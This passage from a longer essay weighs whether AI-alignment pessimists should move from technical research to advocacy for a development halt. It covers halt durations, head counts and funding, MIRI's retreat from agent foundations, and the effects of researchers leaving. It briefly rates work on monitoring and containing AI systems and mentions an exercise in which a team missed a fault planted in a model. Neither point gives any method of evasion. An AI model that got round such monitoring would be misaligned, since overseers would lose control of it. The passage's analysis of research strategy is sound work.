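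The other view is that present-day people can solve alignment given enough time. They would need models to experiment on, which a strict halt might not allow. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group that studied a global pause, suggests a compromise. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The remaining training chips might go to internationally governed "scientific preserves". The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Outside the preserves, alignment researchers could observe how approved models behave but would struggle to test new training methods.

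A decade is probably too short for human enhancement. One reader of MIRI's update pointed out that brain imaging is far from good enough for uploading, and thought that selecting embryos for intelligence might take a century or two to produce much smarter people. Even if one generation were enough, a child conceived today wouldn't finish a doctorate until about 2054. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 24% chance of lasting that long.

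Uploading might be quicker if AI could help with the neuroscience. Another reader suggested that the most capable models built just before a halt might be able to help. That would be a reason to let AI development continue a little longer, which is dangerous if pessimists about alignment are right.

Emulated minds could also be dangerous. One commenter argued that people are fairly safe now only because no one is vastly more powerful than the rest. The commenter thought that even the kindest person, if given superhuman intelligence and left to run for what felt like millions of years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Others replied that an emulation's thinking would be closer to a human's than an AI's would be, and that much smarter minds should be better at avoiding mistakes. They suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that no one could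 dominate. The commenter accepted that uploads would probably be safer than AI built with machine learning, but still didn't think they would be safe enough.

The commenter's view leaves very few ways for a halt to end well. If neither present-day nor enhanced researchers can be trusted to build superintelligence, the halt has to be permanent. MIRI's leaders can avoid that conclusion only if they expect enhanced people to remain trustworthy. Keeping them trustworthy is also an alignment problem, though an easier one because people start out with human values.

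### Research for different lengths of halt

Which alignment research is worth doing depends on how long any halt is likely to last. The table gives rough judgments for someone who thinks alignment is around level 8 on the *Ten Levels* scale.

| Research | No halt | A few years | Several decades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing known faults in today's models | Useful for ordinary safety, but may give false reassurance | Much the same | Low, except for approved models still in use |
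| Monitoring and containing AI systems | High, because it may buy some time | High, because development may restart before alignment is solved | Moderate, for guarding approved models |
| Tests and test models that reveal failures | High, because they could help win a halt | High, because they could help extend it | High, because regulators need them to judge safety cases |
| Interpretability | Moderate, since it may come too late | Moderate to high | High, if researchers can still experiment on models |
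| Theory, such as agent foundations | Low, unless there is a sudden breakthrough | Low to moderate | High |

Research that reveals failures is the only kind rated high in every column. That makes it a good choice for a pessimist who wants to stay in technical work and doesn't know what governments will do, as long as the results reach people outside the companies.

Theory is a much riskier bet. If a theoretical program needs 30 years, a halt has a 5% chance of happening, and a halt that happens has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the program has about a 1% chance of getting the time it needs. Theory may still be worth pursuing, because a pessimist may think everything else has even worse odds, and a few theorists working now could train many more if a halt began.

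The same goes for enhancement. If a halt were certain to last centuries, people could wait until it started and then build the necessary fields from nothing. If it might last only ten or twenty years, they would need researchers ready to begin on the first day, so some would have to start before anyone knew whether a halt was coming.

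## Who should move, and what alignment research loses

If some research has to start before anyone knows whether a halt is coming, not every pessimist should leave alignment research. Who should leave depends on how crowded each kind of work is, how good each person is at each kind, and what the researchers who stay would lose.

### How many people and how much money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 people at 49 organizations worked on the non-technical side of AI safety that year, and about 620 people worked on the technical side. Its author searched for organizations online, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

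The count leaves out people who work on safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. One reader raised the figure for safety staff at a Berkeley research center from 10 to about 18, while another thought only about a quarter of the work at a Cambridge institute with 25 listed staff was relevant.

| | Technical safety | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 2022 | 300 | 100 |
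| People, 2025 | 620 | 500, including about 80 in advocacy |
| Itemized grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million |

Only about 80 of the 500 people in governance work for groups that the analysis classes as advocacy, including 35 at PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI. The others include 50 at the European AI Office and many academics. So although the technical and governance sides are almost equal in size, there are nearly eight technical researchers for every advocate, about twice the ratio of 3.6 that CeSIA's head gave for the United States.

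The grant figures come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one author's database of events and grants since 2005. Recorded grants for governance grew about 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018.

Funding has since grown much faster than the number of people. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice and don't separate research from governance. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives narrower figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

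Coefficient Giving also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A donor and a researcher with the same beliefs could therefore reach different conclusions. The donor's next dollar for technical work would add to a billion already there, but a good researcher who leaves is hard to replace. Someone pessimistic about alignment might reasonably donate to advocacy while continuing to do technical research.

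### When a better researcher should still move

Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of a whole field to do the same amount of good. If so, one more person does half as much good in a field twice the size.

Consider a researcher who achieves twice as much as a typical colleague but would be only a typical advocate. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers would add as many percentage points to *a*, the chance that alignment succeeds without a halt, as doubling the number of advocates would add to *h*, the chance of a halt. With 620 researchers and 80 advocates, one more typical advocate would then raise *h* 7.75 times as much as one more typical researcher would raise *a*. For the pessimist who values one point of *a* as much as 2.6 points of *h*, a typical advocate therefore does about three times as much good as a typical researcher. This researcher should move to advocacy, because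 they do only twice as much good as a typical researcher in their current work.

With CeSIA's ratio of 3.6, a researcher with the same skill and beliefs should stay in research, because a typical advocate would do only 1.4 times as much good as a typical researcher.

Each move also weakens the case for the next one. Starting from 620 researchers and 80 advocates, anyone twice as productive in research should stay once about 33 people have moved. Typical researchers should keep moving until about 114 have left, nearly a fifth of the field. These numbers depend on the assumption about doublings, which nobody has tested. If doubling the number of advocates would add only half as many points to *h*, the researcher in the example should stay even under the first count.

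Large differences in skill matter more than any of this. If Larsen and colleagues are right that the best alignment researchers are worth more than 50 median ones, they should stay on either count. Typical researchers have the best reason to move if their employer would quickly fill their job and they are good at explaining technical ideas to people outside the field.

### The dissent inside MIRI

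An organization can be better than others at two kinds of work and still do best to concentrate on its comparative advantage, the one where its lead is larger. Lisa Thiergart thought MIRI's comparative advantage was research, and her dissenting note in MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes the research she had in mind.

She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental research and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use. She thought that scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. Her priority for the next year or two was working out how to regulate AI with scientifically sound measurements, and she wanted organizations other than AI companies to help develop that knowledge.

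Writing to donors in December 2024, MIRI in effect gave an answer. It said that few scientists were explaining the situation candidly to policymakers or the public, and that it had a record of spreading these ideas. Both sides were therefore arguing from comparative advantage, but Thiergart thought the scarce contribution was technical arguments, while MIRI's leaders thought it was candor.

Events since then partly support both MIRI and Thiergart. MIRI produced a bestseller about extinction, which few research groups could have done, and this suggests it was right about its talent for publicity. But Thiergart doubted that substantial regulatory success would come within one to three years, and nearly three years later no government had agreed to anything like a halt.

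MIRI also followed some of her advice. By June 2024, its technical governance team had commented on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST and on four senators' framework for AI risks. She later co-wrote the paper on verification with Scher. But MIRI did not keep the agent foundations team whose experience she had hoped to use.

### What a US charity may spend on lobbying

MIRI says its status as a US 501(c)(3) charity somewhat limits its policy work. The law allows such charities to do some lobbying but forbids them to support or oppose candidates for office. Many choose a test that limits their lobbying spending to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million.

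A charity that spent $8 million a year, MIRI's projected budget for 2026, could therefore spend about $550,000 on lobbying. It could spend at most a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

These limits cover only attempts to influence legislation, so a charity can publish research, tell people that superintelligence would kill them, or advise an agency on its regulations without using any of its allowance. Treasury regulations count a treaty as legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it. Most of MIRI's campaign for an international halt therefore probably falls outside the limits for now, but the limits could seriously constrain the campaign if it began to succeed.

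The limits matter more for work on particular bills and elections. MIRI works closely with other kinds of organizations that are freer to campaign. Gifts to those groups aren't tax-deductible, so someone with a 35% tax rate may pay about $65 for a $100 gift to MIRI but the full $100 for the same gift to a lobbying group. A researcher who wants to lobby full-time should probably work for one of those groups rather than a charity.

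### What became of MIRI's alignment researchers

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. Over the next two years it gave some support to its agent foundations team and its 2017 projects, but didn't try to expand the team. By 2024 it was doing much less alignment research than before, as a staff member told Roko.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella.

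In a comment on MIRI's newsletter, one reader was surprised that MIRI had rejected the second option. The reader wrote that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on the problems that people would have to solve. Even if much smarter people eventually do that research, the reader argued, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. This seems a strong objection, since MIRI could have sponsored the group without paying for it, although sponsorship would have taken some of its managers' time.

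Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes how the decision affected him as a member of the team. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and then to applications for grants and jobs. A little over a month after losing his job, he still had no funding, so he asked readers for monthly donations. Several people, including some at MIRI, had told him to continue his research instead of switching to something else.

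Demski mainly studies when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. Copying those properties is the easy part, but the system, or a person, also has to trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself without being able to predict in detail what it will do. Few other people work on these questions. The 2025 head count lists eight people at three small organizations devoted to agent foundations, about 1% of the technical field, though it leaves out independent researchers like Demski.

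The line of research recovered by 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. They are working on how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The group is part of Resolution, an alignment organization whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever. That is 20 times MIRI's projected 2026 budget, although agent foundations is only one part of Resolution's work.

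Gillen accepts much of the case for shifting effort to governance. He thinks his team's work, like most AI safety work, probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He also thinks delaying or stopping the race is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at the knowledge alignment needs.

MIRI moved its money and its leaders' attention to communications and governance and hired new people for that work, while several of its theorists continued the same research elsewhere. Its experience is therefore a poor example of researchers leaving for politics. The documented harm to research was that a small line of work lost its main employer over about two years, and Demski spent months looking for funding.

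MIRI's decision wasn't the only reason agent foundations research had shrunk. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, recorded events in the field become rare after 2021, when donors were losing interest in abstract theory and moving towards experiments on language models. But the database covers some years more thoroughly than others, so the scarcity of events is only weak evidence that less work was done, and researchers kept publishing papers on the subject.

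### Whose judgment that the research was failing?

When the people who know a research project best give up on it because they think it is failing, the field probably loses little. This argument works for Soares and Yudkowsky's own projects, but less well for agent foundations, because the researchers who did that work wanted to continue. One MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves in a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, thought the agent foundations team had clearly been worthwhile at the time.

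The commenter on MIRI's 2024 update who counted ten to twenty original thinkers compared alignment to physics in the late 1800s. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they assumed that absolute rest exists. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never gave up that assumption. On this view, progress can look impossible to everyone in a field because they share a wrong assumption, and then come quickly once someone drops it.

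The comparison supports research by people with different assumptions more than it supports keeping every existing project. It could even justify closing MIRI's team if the team shared MIRI's mistakes. It also relies on cases that ended well, since people rarely use as examples the many fields that have been stuck on a problem for decades without an Einstein.

### Fewer pessimists among the researchers

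If pessimists are more likely than optimists to leave, the average optimism of the remaining researchers rises even though none of them has changed their mind. Suppose 124 of the 620 technical researchers give alignment a 5% chance of success and the rest give it 70%. The average is 57%. If 100 of the pessimists leave for governance, the average rises to 67%. A senator who compared surveys from before and after they left might think new results had made the experts more confident.

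Research would also get weaker scrutiny. If three randomly chosen researchers review a paper, the chance that at least one is a pessimist falls from 49% to 13%. Optimists can find mistakes in hopeful papers, but they have less reason to look for ways an apparently successful method could fail on a much stronger system.

This selection effect is still conjecture. MIRI's theorists mostly stayed in research, and the head counts don't measure beliefs. Some prominent pessimists, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, also work at AI companies. Surveys that followed the same people over time, including those who left, would show whether opinion in the field was shifting because people changed their views or only because the field's membership changed.

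Pessimists can also criticize from outside, as Yudkowsky and Soares have done for years. They can point out a bad argument in a company's paper without working there, but they are much less able to check what the company has not published. The Anthropic exercise suggests that this matters, because the team with the least access missed the planted fault.

Leaving a company doesn't always free people to speak. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter describes reporting by Vox's Kelsey Piper on agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from ever criticizing the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI later told them it wouldn't enforce the agreements. But Jacob Coxon probably drew far more attention by resigning from Anthropic than he could have by writing another internal memo. A critic can only use a dramatic resignation once, though, and loses access to the evidence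 after leaving.

### Mentors and newcomers

Senior researchers also train others. Suppose one supervises two newcomers a year, one of whom wouldn't have found another supervisor. If the senior researcher leaves for five years, the field loses five new researchers as well as five years of the senior researcher's own work. The calculation earlier in this section leaves out the lost newcomers, so it somewhat overstates the case for good mentors to move.

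OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest documented case of a team that didn't survive its leaders' departure. OpenAI set it up in 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve alignment within four years, and disbanded it when both left in May 2024. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Neither man left for governance work, and Leike went on to do alignment research at Anthropic, so the case shows how much a team can depend on its leaders, but not what happens when researchers move into governance.

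The loss of mentors at MIRI was probably small because MIRI had already stopped trying to expand the team. Gillen's group plans to recruit more experienced researchers first, then hire interns and junior researchers, so it may train more people than MIRI's team did in its last years.

Pessimism could also keep people from entering the field. The commenter who wrote about the ether worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to attempt difficult conceptual research. The worst result would be a campaign that failed to win a halt but persuaded talented people that research was pointless.

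So far, the overall numbers don't show this. The technical field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while MIRI was publicly saying that alignment was unlikely to succeed. An earlier growth model had predicted 484 people for 2025, but the actual count was 620. The warnings may even have attracted people by convincing them that the problem was important.

Most of the growth in alignment research was in experimental work on existing models. A newcomer whom MIRI had convinced that theory was hopeless might have joined an interpretability team instead, and would still be counted in the total number of researchers. Newcomers might also have chosen experimental work for financial reasons, since theory offered very few jobs. The head counts therefore suggest that pessimism didn't stop people from joining the field, but they don't show whether it changed what people chose to work on.

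### Technical authority in policy debates

Governments listen to some advocates because of their research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could change the debate in 2023 because other scientists already respected their work. If too many researchers leave technical work early, the next generation of advocates may have less authority.

Technical expertise has sometimes led to influence over policy. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety. His alignment research helped qualify him for a job where he could affect policy directly. MIRI's technical governance team has also used technical knowledge to advise governments.

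It is harder to say how quickly a former researcher's authority fades. One reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked, partly as a joke, whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should change its name now that it was mostly an advocacy group, and the question points to a real difficulty. An official may trust a former researcher for many years to explain why alignment is hard, but the researcher's view of the latest model could be out of date within months. People who move into policy can reduce this problem by continuing to work with active researchers or by choosing technical governance research.

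### Going back

A person who isn't sure whether to move can sometimes try it. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example, who does two units of good a year in research, has ten years of work left. This time, they have a 30% chance of being excellent at advocacy and doing six units a year, and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. On average, advocacy is worth 1.8 units a year, slightly less than research.

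The researcher should still try governance for a year if they can return to research. If they are excellent at governance, they stay and do 60 units of work over the decade. If not, they lose the year and perhaps another six months getting back into research, and do 17 units. The average is about 30 units, compared with 20 if they never try. If they couldn't return, the average would be 18, and they should stay in research.

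Returning has become easier in some ways. Manifund lists grants of up to $200,000 for people switching to full-time work on AI safety, with decisions in 12 days on average. Coefficient Giving's expansion means there are more jobs to return to. People have also made comparable moves successfully. Irving left a post in a government institute to help found Resolution, and another of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a permanent university job to work on alignment.

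Researchers would probably find it harder to return to technical work after a long absence. Experimental methods change quickly, and a company might hesitate to give its most sensitive work to someone who had spent five years campaigning to shut the company down. Researchers who want the option to return should keep doing some technical work and avoid committing to an advocacy group for many years.

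Alignment research may lose less when some researchers leave, because AI systems can already find training methods to correct measurable faults. AI is less likely to replace someone like Demski, because no benchmark measures whether a new definition of trust is the right one. Gillen's group joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, but doesn't know how much this will help. Gillen had also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI more capable and so leave less time for alignment. If AI does take over much of the experimental work, theorists may have the strongest reason to stay, even though their work is the least likely to be finished in time.

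A line of research can also recover after people leave it, if others can find out what its researchers learned. Agent foundations had a large published literature and several people who kept working on it without secure jobs, so Resolution could rebuild a team around them. Reward modeling, which trains an AI system to predict what people will approve of, has no separate events in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* after 2017, but the research continued under another name as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

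MIRI's 2017 projects would be much harder to revive, because MIRI kept most of that work private. Demski came to believe this secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from outside feedback. A new group also couldn't easily tell which ideas MIRI had tried or why they failed, and might spend years repeating them. Someone about to leave a small line of research could save their successors much of that time by publishing what didn't work, though they would have reason to withhold results that would help people build more dangerous AI.
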